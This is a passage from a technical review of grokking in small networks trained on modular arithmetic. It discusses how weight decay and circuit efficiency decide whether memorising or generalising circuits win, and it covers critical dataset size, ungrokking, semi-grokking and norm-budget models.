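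Varma and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In networks that ended with a mixture of the two circuits, they found large negative memorising logits for the right answers on training pairs, which the bias probably caused. Part of the early rise in the generalising logit may therefore be memorisation. The bias less easily explains why the generalising logit overtakes the memorising one, since for a pure lookup table the extracted logit would exceed the residual only if the network had trained on more than half the pairs. The bias also barely affects restricted loss, which uses five frequencies instead of 56. Those five would give the same lookup table a lead of only about 0.13, too little to lower the loss noticeably.

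### Removal without a push

As the generalising circuit increases the correct answer's lead, the gradient that maintains the memorising circuit shrinks. Cleanup does not require the generalising circuit to act on the memorising one directly. The memorising circuit answers the training pairs correctly, so weakening it does not lower the data loss unless the two circuits interfere in parameters they share.

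Weight decay alone is fast enough to finish removing the memorising circuit. It would shrink a parameter that receives no data gradient to 1% of its size over the 4,600 passes of cleanup, and to about 1/3,000 over the 8,000 passes of circuit formation. Yet enough of the memorising circuit survived to harm test accuracy until the end of circuit formation, so the data gradient must have counteracted the decay for much of that time.

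The memorising circuit decays during cleanup, but it would not decay if it were the only circuit. In the two-circuit simulation that accompanies Theorem D.4, a memorising circuit alone settles at a weight of about 7.4, but its weight ends at about 1 when the generalising circuit is present. The removal also does not depend on a falling total norm, since the networks whose norm Truong and colleagues held fixed also generalised.

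In Pearce and colleagues' thirty-digit task, the removal of the memorising circuit can be seen in the weights on the 27 useless digits. Test accuracy jumps when the last of these weights disappear, but most of the network's weights move smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. The removal is unusually complete because the task uses a penalty on absolute values, which takes the same amount off every weight at each step. An unused weight therefore soon reaches zero, whereas ordinary weight decay would only keep shrinking it by a fixed proportion.

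Their network for addition modulo 67 shows that removing the memorising circuit need not be the only source of late improvement, since part of the generalising circuit was apparently still forming. Test loss resumed falling after a short plateau at 45,000 steps. At the same time, a group of neurons that shared one frequency began to form a regular pattern, and their combined output became closer to a clean wave.

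### Turning decay on and off

Applying decay for only part of training tests more directly when it matters. Ali (2026) did this in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, using small transformers and a task that combines two rules. Each of eight symbols stands for a rule, which is a fixed random reshuffling of 16 keys. Given a key and two symbols, the network has to apply the first reshuffling and then the second. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and is tested on the other 19.

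Each network trained for 20,000 steps, and Ali applied decay in a single window of 5,000. For comparison, one group had no decay and another had a quarter of the strength throughout, so that the total amount was the same. The test accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Steps with decay | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0–5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000–20,000 | 0.74 |
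| All 20,000 | 0.91 |

The late window is good evidence that weight decay can remove the memorising circuit after it has formed. These networks trained for 15,000 steps without decay, and 5,000 final steps with it were still enough to move most of them away from memorisation. (Ali's introduction gives 0.15 for this window, but the detailed results give 0.735 twice.) When decay was applied only from step 5,000 to 10,000, the network kept its general solution for another 10,000 steps without decay. This may not always hold, since Pearce and colleagues found a small network without weight decay that began to generalise and then went back to memorising.

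Ali proposes that decay has to act after the network has memorised the data but before the general solution develops. In a simplified model, the memorising circuit develops at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights, while the generalising circuit develops at a rate proportional to the square of that size. With small initial weights, memorisation finishes first and its gradient vanishes. Decay then shrinks the memorising circuit, which brings back some error on the training data, and the generalising circuit grows by correcting that error. Decay therefore has an earlier role, while the generalising circuit is still growing.

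The results don't fit the theory well for either the early or the late window. The theory predicts that late decay has no effect, yet accuracy reached 0.74 with the late window. It also predicts no effect from decay that ends before memorisation is complete, which Ali estimates happens between steps 200 and 500, but the early window lasted until step 5,000. Shifting that window only 100 steps later raised accuracy to 0.61, and shifting it 400 steps later raised it to 0.93. A more likely explanation for the early window's result is that decay was too strong for a newly initialised network. The windows used a strength of 0.004, and at the same initial weight scale, constant decay of 0.003 or more from the first step also left most networks unable to generalise.

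The algorithm as printed multiplies the decay by the learning rate of 0.003, so a whole window would shrink an unsupported weight by only 6%, which is hardly enough to remove a circuit. If the code omitted the learning rate, the same window would shrink the weight by a factor of about 500 million. The removal explanation makes sense only if the code did omit it.

Ali also tried addition modulo 67 and found no critical window. With constant decay, the network generalised at about step 700. With decay only between 10% and 60% of the run, it generalised at about step 3,500. But one schedule isn't enough to rule out a window, and decay began late in this one. If the run lasted 15,000 to 20,000 steps, like most of Ali's others, decay started between steps 1,500 and 2,000, and the network took at least another 1,500 steps to generalise. If the generalising circuit had already formed and only cleanup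 remained, this should have taken less than the 700 steps that the whole process took with constant decay. The delay suggests that decay matters before cleanup, although cleanup may also have taken longer because the memorising weights had had more time to grow.

### How decay changes features during the plateau

The theory of Pracher and colleagues gives decay this earlier role explicitly, because the error that decay leaves after memorisation is what strengthens the missing features. Let $y$ be the size of one component of the target and, as before, $\Lambda$ how strongly the output along it responds to changes in the parameters. If the error adjusts quickly while $\Lambda$ changes slowly, their equations reduce to

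$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $a$ measures how much the remaining error strengthens the response. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the error, and the second is ordinary decay. Both are multiplied by $\lambda$, so without decay there would be no error left to learn from and the features would stop changing.

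The network produces a fraction $\Lambda/(\Lambda+2\lambda)$ of the component. With $\lambda = 1$ and $ay = 100$, a component that starts at $\Lambda = 0.5$ rises smoothly from 20% to 82% of its target. Test accuracy can still jump, because many unseen examples may switch to the right answer at about the same value of $\Lambda$.

Pracher and colleagues tested this on modular addition with a one-hidden-layer network. The Fourier structure in its responses kept developing after training accuracy was already perfect, as the theory requires. The agreement on the length of the delay is weaker evidence because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features can produce the same relationship.

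The theory assumes squared error, under which a perfect fit leaves no gradient. With cross-entropy, some gradient always remains, so decay may speed up the growth of general features without being necessary. The theory also doesn't explain why the memorising circuit disappears. A memorised component matches the training labels too, so its $y$ is above zero, and the equation for a single component doesn't distinguish it from one that generalises.

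## Whether the efficiency theory's predictions hold

In the runs described so far, the generalising circuit eventually replaces the memorising one. If efficiency is the reason, this should happen only when the training set is large. On a small enough training set, the network should memorise instead, even if it has already learned the general rule. Varma and colleagues derived this and several related predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113. These tests are a better check on the theory than grokking itself, because the theory was designed to explain grokking.

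### Why memorising costs more with each example

Take one classifier trained with weight decay on $D$ examples, and another trained on the same examples plus one more. The second should not be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would have about the same data loss on the original examples with a smaller norm, and training on those examples should already have found it. (This assumes that training finds the lowest total loss, which matters later.)

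Adding a training example lowers a classifier's efficiency only if the classifier gets the example wrong, because fitting it then takes extra parameter norm. A generalising circuit gets every new example right, so its efficiency should not depend on $D$. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so its efficiency should fall as $D$ grows.

Varma and colleagues also suppose that memorising is more efficient when there are only a handful of examples, say fewer than five. The two efficiencies then cross at some training set size, which they call the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$. A network should grok if its training set is well above this size and go on memorising if it is well below. Some tasks may have so few possible inputs that even training on all of them would not be enough for grokking.

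A simple case shows what sets the critical size. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, each memorised example adds $c$ to the squared norm, while the general rule needs a squared norm of $g$ however many examples there are. Memorising then needs $cD$, and the two are equal at

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g}{c}.$$

This is the number of answers that a network could memorise with the squared norm that the rule takes up. The paper assumes only that the cost of memorising rises with $D$, and the straight line is a simplification. Putting these norms into Theorem D.4, for $\kappa < 2$, gives the ratio of the two circuits' weights at the minimum:

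$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

With the simulation's $\kappa = 1.2$, the exponent is 1.5, so the generalising circuit is 2.8 times as strong as the memorising one at twice the critical size and about a third as strong at half the critical size. With $\kappa = 1.8$, the exponent is 9, and the generalising circuit is 512 times as strong at twice the critical size.

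The decay strength $\alpha$ appears in neither formula. Decay must be present for efficiency to matter, but on this theory its strength affects only how long the network takes to settle, not which circuit wins.

### Efficiency in networks with one circuit

To measure each circuit's efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only that circuit. For memorising, they gave the training pairs random labels so that there was no rule to learn. For generalising, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept the networks in which the trigonometric part made up more than 95% of the norm of the logits. They varied the random seed, the decay strength and the number of examples, and recorded the correct answer's logit and the parameter norm at the end of each run. They sorted the runs into six groups by the size of the logit and plotted parameter norm against dataset size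 within each group.

The curves followed the trends the theory predicts. Memorising networks needed more parameter norm to produce the same logit as the number of training examples grew, while the norm that generalising networks needed stayed flat.

The differences between seeds were large, however. Memorising networks varied much more in norm than generalising ones, and at the extremes they could be more efficient. Across all the generalising networks, a larger norm didn't seem to go with larger logits, though it did among runs with the same seed and dataset size. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which of several circuits for the same algorithm a network finds, for example which key frequencies it uses.

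Random labels are a reasonable stand-in for real memorisation. With the true labels, a memorising circuit could save norm by storing $a+b$ and $b+a$ as one fact, which it can't do with random labels. But if the training set has 2,000 of the 12,769 pairs, only about one training pair in six has its mirror image in the set, so merging them would reduce the number of facts by about 8%.

A bigger weakness is that the flat curve comes from large training sets, so the theory relies on extrapolating it to the smaller sizes where the two curves should cross. The researchers also didn't use the curves to calculate a critical size in advance. The measurements support the argument about how efficiency changes with $D$, but evidence for the crossing point has to come from other experiments.

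### Ungrokking

If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, the memorising circuit becomes the more efficient one, so the network should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

They trained networks on the full addition table until they answered everything correctly, continued training on a small subset, and measured accuracy on the removed pairs. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero on the smallest subsets, even though training accuracy stayed at 100%. It stayed high on the largest, with a sharp transition in between. They also found this loss of generalization, called ungrokking, on many of the nine other tasks they tried, in runs of 100,000 steps on the reduced data.

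Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is an unusual case of it, because the trigonometric circuit already answers every pair remaining in the training data correctly. Further training nevertheless weakens the circuit and replaces it with a lookup table.

This is the strongest evidence for the theory. In ordinary grokking, the outcome could depend on which circuit develops first, but here the generalising circuit develops first and still loses. Slow feature learning doesn't explain the result either, since the network has already learned the useful features.

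In the model behind Theorem D.4, a circuit with a weight near zero cannot grow if $\kappa > 2$ and another circuit already fits the data. During ungrokking, the memorising circuit evidently can grow from near zero, so either real networks behave more like the case $\kappa < 2$, or the two circuits share parameters in a way the model leaves out.

The reinforcement hypothesis from the early discussions of grokking makes a similar prediction, so the result does not single out efficiency. Under this hypothesis, cutting the training set from 12,769 pairs to 500 makes a parameter that serves a single pair about 25 times larger relative to one that serves them all, and the decay strength cancels out of this ratio too. Measuring norms and logits before and after ungrokking could help distinguish the two explanations.

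### Why the strength of decay need not matter

Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment with a range of decay strengths and plotted final test accuracy against the size of the subset. The curves almost overlapped, as predicted. The same was true of most, but not all, of the other tasks.

This seems to contradict Verma's three-regime theorem, in which weak decay can favour memorising because the memorising network may fit the training data better.

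To see how this would move the critical size, let the memorising and generalising networks have data losses $\ell_M$ and $\ell_G$ and complexities $kD$ and $kD_{\text{crit}}$. Memorising has the lower total loss whenever

$$D < D_{\text{crit}} + \frac{\ell_G - \ell_M}{\alpha k}.$$

If the data losses are equal, the last term vanishes, leaving only $D_{\text{crit}}$. Suppose instead that the generalising network's data loss is higher by 0.01 and that $k = 0.02$. The transition then moves up by 50 examples at $\alpha = 0.01$ and by 500 at $\alpha = 0.001$. The ungrokking curves would have separated visibly unless the decay strengths were very similar.

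The efficiency theory has no such term because it assumes the generalising circuit can match the memorising circuit's logits, and therefore its data loss. The theory requires only that each circuit could reach the other's loss, not that the two networks end up with equal losses.

The prediction also requires that, as logits increase, both circuits' parameter norms grow at the same rate, which the paper's model assumes by using the same $\kappa$ for both. If one circuit's norm grew faster, the circuit that needs less norm at low confidence might need more at high confidence. Decay strength would then affect the critical size, because it determines how confident the network becomes. The overlapping curves suggest that this effect is small for modular addition.

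The threshold of about 0.016 that Verma measured doesn't contradict these curves. It probably reflects limited training time, whereas Varma and colleagues make their prediction for networks that have finished training.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theory allows two outcomes. Training may end with only one circuit, so that the network either groks or doesn't. It may instead end with a mixture, in which case test accuracy should rise late and stop partway. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking and acknowledge that their theory does not strictly imply it. Finding it shows that mixtures occur, but failing to find it would not have refuted the theory.

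Semi-grokking was hard to find because small training sets make grokking extremely slow, the critical size varies with the seed, and even a slight imbalance between the circuits pushes test accuracy towards one extreme. The researchers therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that some seeds would produce evenly matched circuits. At least six runs clearly ended in semi-grokking. One example they show reached a test accuracy of 83%.

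Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully. The standard grokking experiment lasts only 40,000 passes. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy went to 100%. At 32 million passes the test loss rose again, and nobody has explained why.

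Varma and colleagues suspect that each plateau ends when training strengthens a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn. They also guess that many of the six or so semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, these networks are weak evidence for a stable mixture at the minimum. The guess also fits badly with the requirement that no circuits have intermediate speed and efficiency. That requirement may hold well enough on large training sets, where the first generalising circuit to develop is already much more efficient than memorising. It may fail near the critical size, where small differences in efficiency decide the outcome.

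*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also reports semi-grokking on modular addition, so the effect does not depend on one laboratory's setup. For a model with a hidden size of 64, it appeared with 2,000 to 3,000 training examples, and across models the range was about 1,000 examples wide. The paper puts the critical dataset size for that model at about 3,000 and treats it as specific to each model, so a figure of 1,500 or 2,000 does not apply to modular addition in general.

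Mixtures are easier to produce by ungrokking. In the runs on 390 to 1,494 examples, the estimated ratio of trigonometric to memorising logits rose steadily with the number of examples, as the theory predicts. However, it rose by six orders of magnitude, while the simple formula above gives a factor of only about 7.5 with $\kappa = 1.2$. A $\kappa$ of about 1.8 would fit better, but much of the difference may come from dividing by a memorising logit near zero, which is also the quantity this method measures worst.

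### Two values for one critical size

A network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 examples to reach about 70% test accuracy, but one that had first grokked on the full table needed only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on how efficient the two circuits are, both networks should have needed the same number. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

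One of their checks suggests which number is closer to the truth. They trained networks on the same small training sets, starting some from a grokked network and others from random weights. In every case, the grokked start led to a lower training loss, so the networks trained from random weights had not found the best solution available. With 1,200 examples, for instance, a general solution may well have the lowest total loss even though training from random weights may not find it.

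The derivation of the critical size assumes that training finds the minimum, and here that assumption fails. The prediction that fewer examples favour memorising still holds along both routes, but one can't infer the relative efficiency of two circuits from whether a network groks.

The choice of training examples also matters, not only their number. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some choices of training pairs limit the test accuracy that grokking can reach, and that adding data need not raise it. The efficiency argument can accommodate this, because the memorising circuit needs norm for the examples it would otherwise get wrong, and some selections may leave out pairs on which a partial rule fails. But then $D$ stands for an average over random training sets.

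Later work often uses "critical size" to mean the amount of data below which networks fail to grok in the time available. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a network with 12,000 parameters, calls the critical size the mechanistic counterpart of the data threshold it measures. That threshold can be far above the critical size. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), none of 16 networks grokked on 25% of the data within the training budget. For a table with 113 possible answers, that is roughly 3,200 pairs, well above the sizes at which Varma and colleagues saw full generalisation after millions of passes. All 16 networks shared a single choice of training pairs, however, so the result may partly reflect that choice. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found that, close to the boundary between grokking and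 failing to grok, random variation could determine whether a network grokked within 150,000 steps.

### Grokking with a teacher

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to have produced grokking below the critical size and refuted explanations based on falling norm. They first trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the table for addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then used knowledge distillation to train a second network, the student, on the same operation modulo 107, with the first network as its teacher. The student's loss combined the usual error on its own training examples with a term for how far its probabilities were from the teacher's.

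Networks trained on 20% of the table without a teacher did not grok within 30,000 passes, with or without weight decay. With a teacher, they generalised quickly even without weight decay, while their parameter norm kept rising. Weight decay did improve the final accuracy.

The runs probably weren't below the efficiency theory's critical size. Singh and colleagues put the threshold at 25% of the table because their networks did not grok with that much data or less. But 20% of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples. If the two moduli are at all comparable, that is more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their 200 semi-grokking runs. Those runs took millions of passes, so a run of thirty thousand is too short to show that generalisation is impossible with so little data.

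A teacher should also lower the critical size. An ordinary label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's output gives a probability for every possible answer, and a memorising student would have to store all of these probabilities for each example. If the general rule can produce them with less parameter norm, memorising becomes less efficient in comparison, and the student should learn the rule from fewer examples. A student that generalises with a teacher is therefore little evidence about the critical size without one.

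The rising norm does refute the claim that generalising requires weight decay or a falling norm. Earlier runs without decay had already refuted it, and Varma and colleagues call grokking without decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent's tendency towards efficient solutions, through margin maximisation, may replace the penalty.

The rise in norm does not refute the claim that the generalising circuit is more efficient, because Singh and colleagues compare the student's final norm with its norm at the start of training. Testing the claim requires a comparison with a memorising network that produces logits of the same size. One would also expect the norm to rise under their loss function, which replaces softmax with StableMax. StableMax turns a positive logit $x$ into $x+1$ instead of $e^x$ before dividing by the sum. Probabilities then approach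 1 slowly, so larger logits keep lowering the loss long after every answer is correct. Without weight decay, nothing stops the weights from growing to produce those larger logits.

Their runs without a teacher give some support to the role of decay. With 30% of the table, networks trained with AdamW and a decay strength of 1 grokked, while those trained with Adam and no decay did not within 15,000 steps.

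Another of their experiments is relevant to the gap between 2,000 examples and 800 to 1,000. They took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and trained it further on addition modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly, without the usual delay. On a training set below their 25% threshold, accuracy was already around 92% before jumping to 100% at about 28,000 steps. As in the ungrokking runs, a network that started with a general solution needed less data to end up with one.

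### Ungrokking since 2023

No direct replication of the ungrokking experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. When Singh and colleagues continued training their network on a new task without a teacher, it immediately lost the ability to add modulo 113. This was ordinary forgetting rather than ungrokking, because the new task had different answers to many of the same sums.

Some networks lose a general solution even though their training set stays the same. In Verma's long runs, this happened to two of the five networks trained at a decay strength of 1. Across all four strengths in that experiment, 16 of 20 networks still generalised at the end, including all five at 0.1. The efficiency theory doesn't predict these losses, because the networks trained on half the table, which is far above any estimate of the critical size. There are too few runs to tell whether stronger decay makes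 such losses more likely.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a related loss during pretraining on an unchanging stream of data. A model learned a rare rule, then stopped following it as a more frequent competing pattern took over. How often the data supported a rule predicted whether it would survive, which resembles a critical size. But the rule was replaced by another pattern in the data, not by memorised examples, and adding back up to three times the matching evidence did not restore the behaviour. If the amount of evidence alone decided which solution a model ended with, enough of it should have brought the rule back.

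## Whether there is a limited budget of norm

Weight decay penalises parameter norm but doesn't fix the total. The total depends on how much a larger norm reduces the training loss relative to the penalty it adds. Varma and colleagues write that norm is "reallocated" from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, which suggests a fixed supply, but the total can change.

One of their plots groups the ungrokking runs by final parameter norm. Within each group, the trigonometric circuit was stronger relative to the memorising one in runs with more training examples. They describe this as a fixed norm moving from one circuit to the other, but the norm is fixed only because they grouped the runs by it. The runs had different decay strengths and random seeds, and no single network kept its norm constant while dividing it differently.

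### A price for squared norm

The squared norms of circuits with separate parameters add, so the penalty has a separate term for each circuit. Its slope with respect to any parameter of circuit A is $\alpha$ times that parameter, so doubling the parameters of circuit B doesn't change the pull of decay on A. Each unit of squared norm adds $\alpha/2$ to the total loss, regardless of the network's current norm.

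Household electricity works the same way. At a fixed price per unit, one household's consumption doesn't affect its neighbour's bill. If the two shared a small generator, each would have less power available when the other used more.

Suppose a network learns two unrelated tasks with separate circuits, and the data loss is the sum of the losses on the two tasks. If norm is only penalized, each circuit settles at the norm it would have had without the other, whereas if the total norm were fixed, dropping one task would leave more norm for the other. In grokking, the two circuits work on the same task and contribute to the same logits, so they affect each other even when norm is only penalized.

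### How one circuit weakens another

The model behind Theorem D.4 shows how this happens, most simply for $\kappa = 2$. (Varma and colleagues use 1.2 in their simulation, so this case is a variation on their model and not one of their results.) Let $c_i$ be the scale of circuit $i$'s parameters, equal to 1 when the circuit's weight is 1. For $\kappa = 2$, the circuit's weight is $c_i^2$ and its squared norm is $c_i^2P_i^2$. The total loss is

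$$L_{\text{data}}(W) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i c_i^2P_i^2, \qquad W = \sum_i c_i^2.$$

Let $g = -dL_{\text{data}}/dW$, the amount by which the data loss falls for each extra unit of combined weight. Gradient descent with small steps then gives

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \left(2g - \alpha P_i^2\right)c_i,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. A circuit grows if $2g$ is greater than $\alpha P_i^2$ and shrinks if it is smaller. The other circuits appear in this equation only through $g$, which falls as the combined weight rises.

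In the simulation, the penalty strength is 0.005, and the norms are 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. On its own, the memorising circuit stops growing when $2g = 0.005 \times 4 = 0.02$. At that gradient, a generalising circuit of any size grows at a rate of $0.02 - 0.005 = 0.015$. As it grows, the logits rise and $g$ falls, so the memorising circuit starts to shrink. By the time the generalising circuit stops growing, $2g$ has fallen to 0.005 and the memorising circuit is shrinking at a rate of $0.02 - 0.005 = 0.015$. The memorising circuit still decays by the same fraction of its size, but most of the gradient that balanced this decay has gone.

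With 113 possible answers, the memorising circuit alone would settle at a weight of about 9.3 and a squared norm of about 37. After the switch, the generalising circuit's weight and squared norm are both about 10.7. If norm moved from one circuit to the other, the generalising circuit would have a squared norm of about 37.

These rates assume that training adjusts $c_i$ itself. A real network adjusts the underlying parameters. If a circuit's parameters keep their proportions to one another, the growth rate is instead

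$$\frac{1}{c_i}\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \frac{2g}{P_i^2} - \alpha.$$

Each circuit stops growing at the same $g$ as before, but decay now removes the same fraction of every circuit, as in the update rule. The generalising circuit's initial growth rate is still 0.015. The memorising circuit's final rate of decline is only 0.00375, because decay alone cannot shrink a circuit faster than 0.005 and a small gradient still offsets part of the decay.

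Subtracting one circuit's rate from the other's gives $2g(1 - \tfrac14) = 1.5g$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so in this version decay doesn't directly favour either circuit. The data gradient favours the generalising circuit, because the same change in norm raises its logits more. Decay matters because it keeps $g$ from falling towards zero once the network has memorised the data. Without decay, the generalising circuit would still gain on the memorising one, but more and more slowly, which resembles the long delays in networks that grok without weight decay.

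A new circuit's prospects also depend on $\kappa$. In the version with $c_i$ as the trained quantity, the general growth rate is

$$\kappa g\,c_i^{\kappa-2} - \alpha P_i^2.$$

For $\kappa < 2$, the first term is very large when $c_i$ is small, so a new circuit always grows. For $\kappa > 2$, the first term is close to zero when $c_i$ is small, so even a more efficient new circuit shrinks at first. This produces the local minimum described earlier, and training may never reach the global minimum. With norms of 1 and 2, the generalising circuit needs more than a quarter of the memorising circuit's scale to start growing if $\kappa = 3$, and more than half if $\kappa = 4$. An established circuit can therefore prevent a more efficient one from growing even if total norm is not limited.

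### What a fixed total would do

Suppose that training rescaled all the parameters after every step to keep the total squared norm constant. If $s_j$ is circuit $j$'s share of the squared norm, the growth rate of circuit $i$ would be

$$2g\left(\frac{1}{P_i^2} - \sum_j \frac{s_j}{P_j^2}\right).$$

Each circuit's growth now depends on how it compares with the average. For norms of 1 and 2, the generalising circuit grows at $1.5g(1-s)$, where $s$ is its share, and the memorising circuit shrinks at $1.5gs$. The generalising circuit's growth directly shrinks the memorising one, because each rescaling scales both circuits down to remove the norm that the update added. The decay strength doesn't appear in either rate because the rescaling undoes decay.

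The ratio between the circuits' scales still changes at a rate of $1.5g$, as it does under a penalty on the norm, because multiplying all the parameters by the same number doesn't change their ratio. Seeing one circuit replace another therefore doesn't show that there is a fixed budget of norm. The total norm is more informative. If the squared norm had stayed at 37 in the example above, the generalising circuit would have reached a weight of 37 instead of 10.7.

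The two cases are also easy to confuse at the end of training. Suppose that a network has reached the minimum of the total loss and has squared norm $N$. No network with a squared norm of $N$ or less can have a lower data loss, because its total loss would then be lower too. The network therefore has the lowest data loss possible within a budget of $N$. But $N$ is a result of training with a given weight decay coefficient, and nobody set it beforehand.

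Truong and colleagues imposed a fixed limit by clamping the norm, and their networks still grokked. When they left the norm free, it behaved more like a quantity that is penalised than one with a fixed limit. It rose during memorisation, peaked near step 340 and then fell. The norm at which networks grokked was lower when weight decay was stronger, at about 63 for a decay strength of 0.3, 55 for 1 and 49 for 3. It also depended on the task, rising from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97. It was otherwise nearly constant, but these differences suggest that it was not a fixed budget.

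Stronger weight decay thus went with a smaller norm, although a tenfold increase in decay lowered the norm by only about a fifth. The effect is also modest in the $\kappa = 2$ model, where raising $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the generalising circuit's final squared norm from 10.7 to 8.4. The comparison is rough because Truong and colleagues recorded the norm when each network first generalised, and it could change afterwards.

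### Circuits that share parameters

All of this assumes separate parameters. Suppose instead that two circuits use the same weight matrix, and that one needs the entries $a$ and the other the entries $b$. The matrix then holds $a + b$, and its squared norm is

$$\|a+b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 + 2\,a\cdot b.$$

The last term depends on both circuits. Take $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, which each have a squared norm of 1. Their sum has a squared norm of 3.2 instead of 2. If the first entry of $b$ is $-0.6$, the sum has a squared norm of 0.8. So the penalty for adding one circuit can itself be higher or lower because of the other. But the network stores only the sum, and many choices of $a$ and $b$ give the same sum, so there may be no fact about how much of the norm belongs to each circuit.

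Two circuits may also use the same parameters for the same purpose. If each needs an embedding with a squared norm of 4 and an output map with a squared norm of 2, their total squared norm is 12 with separate embeddings and 8 with a shared one. Once the first circuit exists, the second adds 2 to the total if it shares the embedding, instead of 6.

This kind of sharing can change which circuits survive. Let a common embedding have scale $h$, and let the two output maps have scales $b_G$ and $b_M$, with norms $P_G = 1$ and $P_M = 2$ at scale 1. The circuits' weights are $hb_G$ and $hb_M$. Their output maps change as

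$$\frac{db_G}{dt} = gh - \alpha P_G^2\,b_G, \qquad \frac{db_M}{dt} = gh - \alpha P_M^2\,b_M.$$

Both stop changing when $b_G/b_M = P_M^2/P_G^2 = 4$, so the memorising circuit keeps a fifth of the combined weight. With separate parameters and the same number of layers, it would have disappeared. It survives here because the gradient on its output map is proportional to $h$, which the generalising circuit helps to keep large. Real circuits for modular addition probably overlap less than this, since a lookup table can work without numbers arranged in circles.

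*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how far such sharing can go in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper splits the model's computation into direct connections between input tokens, positions, internal features and output tokens, and counts about 331 million of them, over a hundred times the number of parameters. All of these connections pass through a vector of 256 numbers, so training can't set each connection independently.

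Some of these connections are useless. When the model reads the token "IN", as in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct connection from that token to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Weight decay acts on the parameters, so it can't shrink this one connection without changing others. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, but most of them have no parameters of their own, so removing those frees no norm.

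The 256 numbers are more plausibly a limited supply than norm is, because their quantity is fixed before training and lowering the decay strength doesn't add any. Varma and colleagues list the capacity of such bottlenecks, along with interference between circuits, among the constraints that their theory leaves out. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survive in a larger embedding, which also makes sense if the limit is capacity. Even this limit is soft, though, because the tiny language model passes signals from thousands of tokens and features through its 256 numbers, with some interference.

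### Changing the decay on individual neurons

If a shortage of norm kept some neurons out of use, bringing them back should require more norm or make the network less confident. *Grokking Can Be Steered* offers a way to check this. Its main network adds modulo 31 and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The measure is how evenly the first layer's neurons contribute to the next layer. If $a_j$ is the norm of the outgoing weights of neuron $j$ and there are $n$ neurons, their participation is

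$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

It is 1 if all the norms are equal and $1/n$ if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. The optimiser was Adam with the decay term added to the gradient. At each step, the researchers calculated the factor that would bring each neuron's gradient to the layer's average length. They then applied this factor to the gradient, the decay term, both or neither:

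| What the factor multiplies or divides | Participation | Neurons almost unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.606 | 84 | 0.995 |
| Gradient multiplied | 0.993 | 0 | 0.976 |
| Decay divided | 0.993 | 0 | 0.979 |
| Both multiplied | 0.574 | 92 | 0.996 |

A participation of 0.606 is equivalent to about 155 equally strong neurons, and 0.993 to about 254. Changing the decay alone had the same effect on participation as changing the gradient alone. The ratio of gradient to decay that keeps a neuron in use also determines growth in the $\kappa = 2$ equation.

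A shortage of norm doesn't explain the unused neurons. In a separate comparison, the network with equalised gradients effectively used about a hundred more neurons than the ordinary network, with nearly the same total parameter norm (26.7 versus 26.1). The correct logit's average lead, a measure of confidence, was also similar (5.2 versus 5.0). Test accuracy was about two percentage points lower in the network with equalised gradients.

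The neurons fall out of use because Adam adds the decay to the gradient and divides the sum by its recent size. A neuron with a small gradient therefore still gets a full-sized update, and most of that update shrinks its weights. Because a neuron's gradient depends on its outgoing weights, shrinking those weights tends to make the gradient smaller still. When the researchers randomly reassigned the same gradient lengths among the neurons at every step, participation rose to 0.992, so the circuit becomes concentrated only if the same neurons keep getting the larger gradients.

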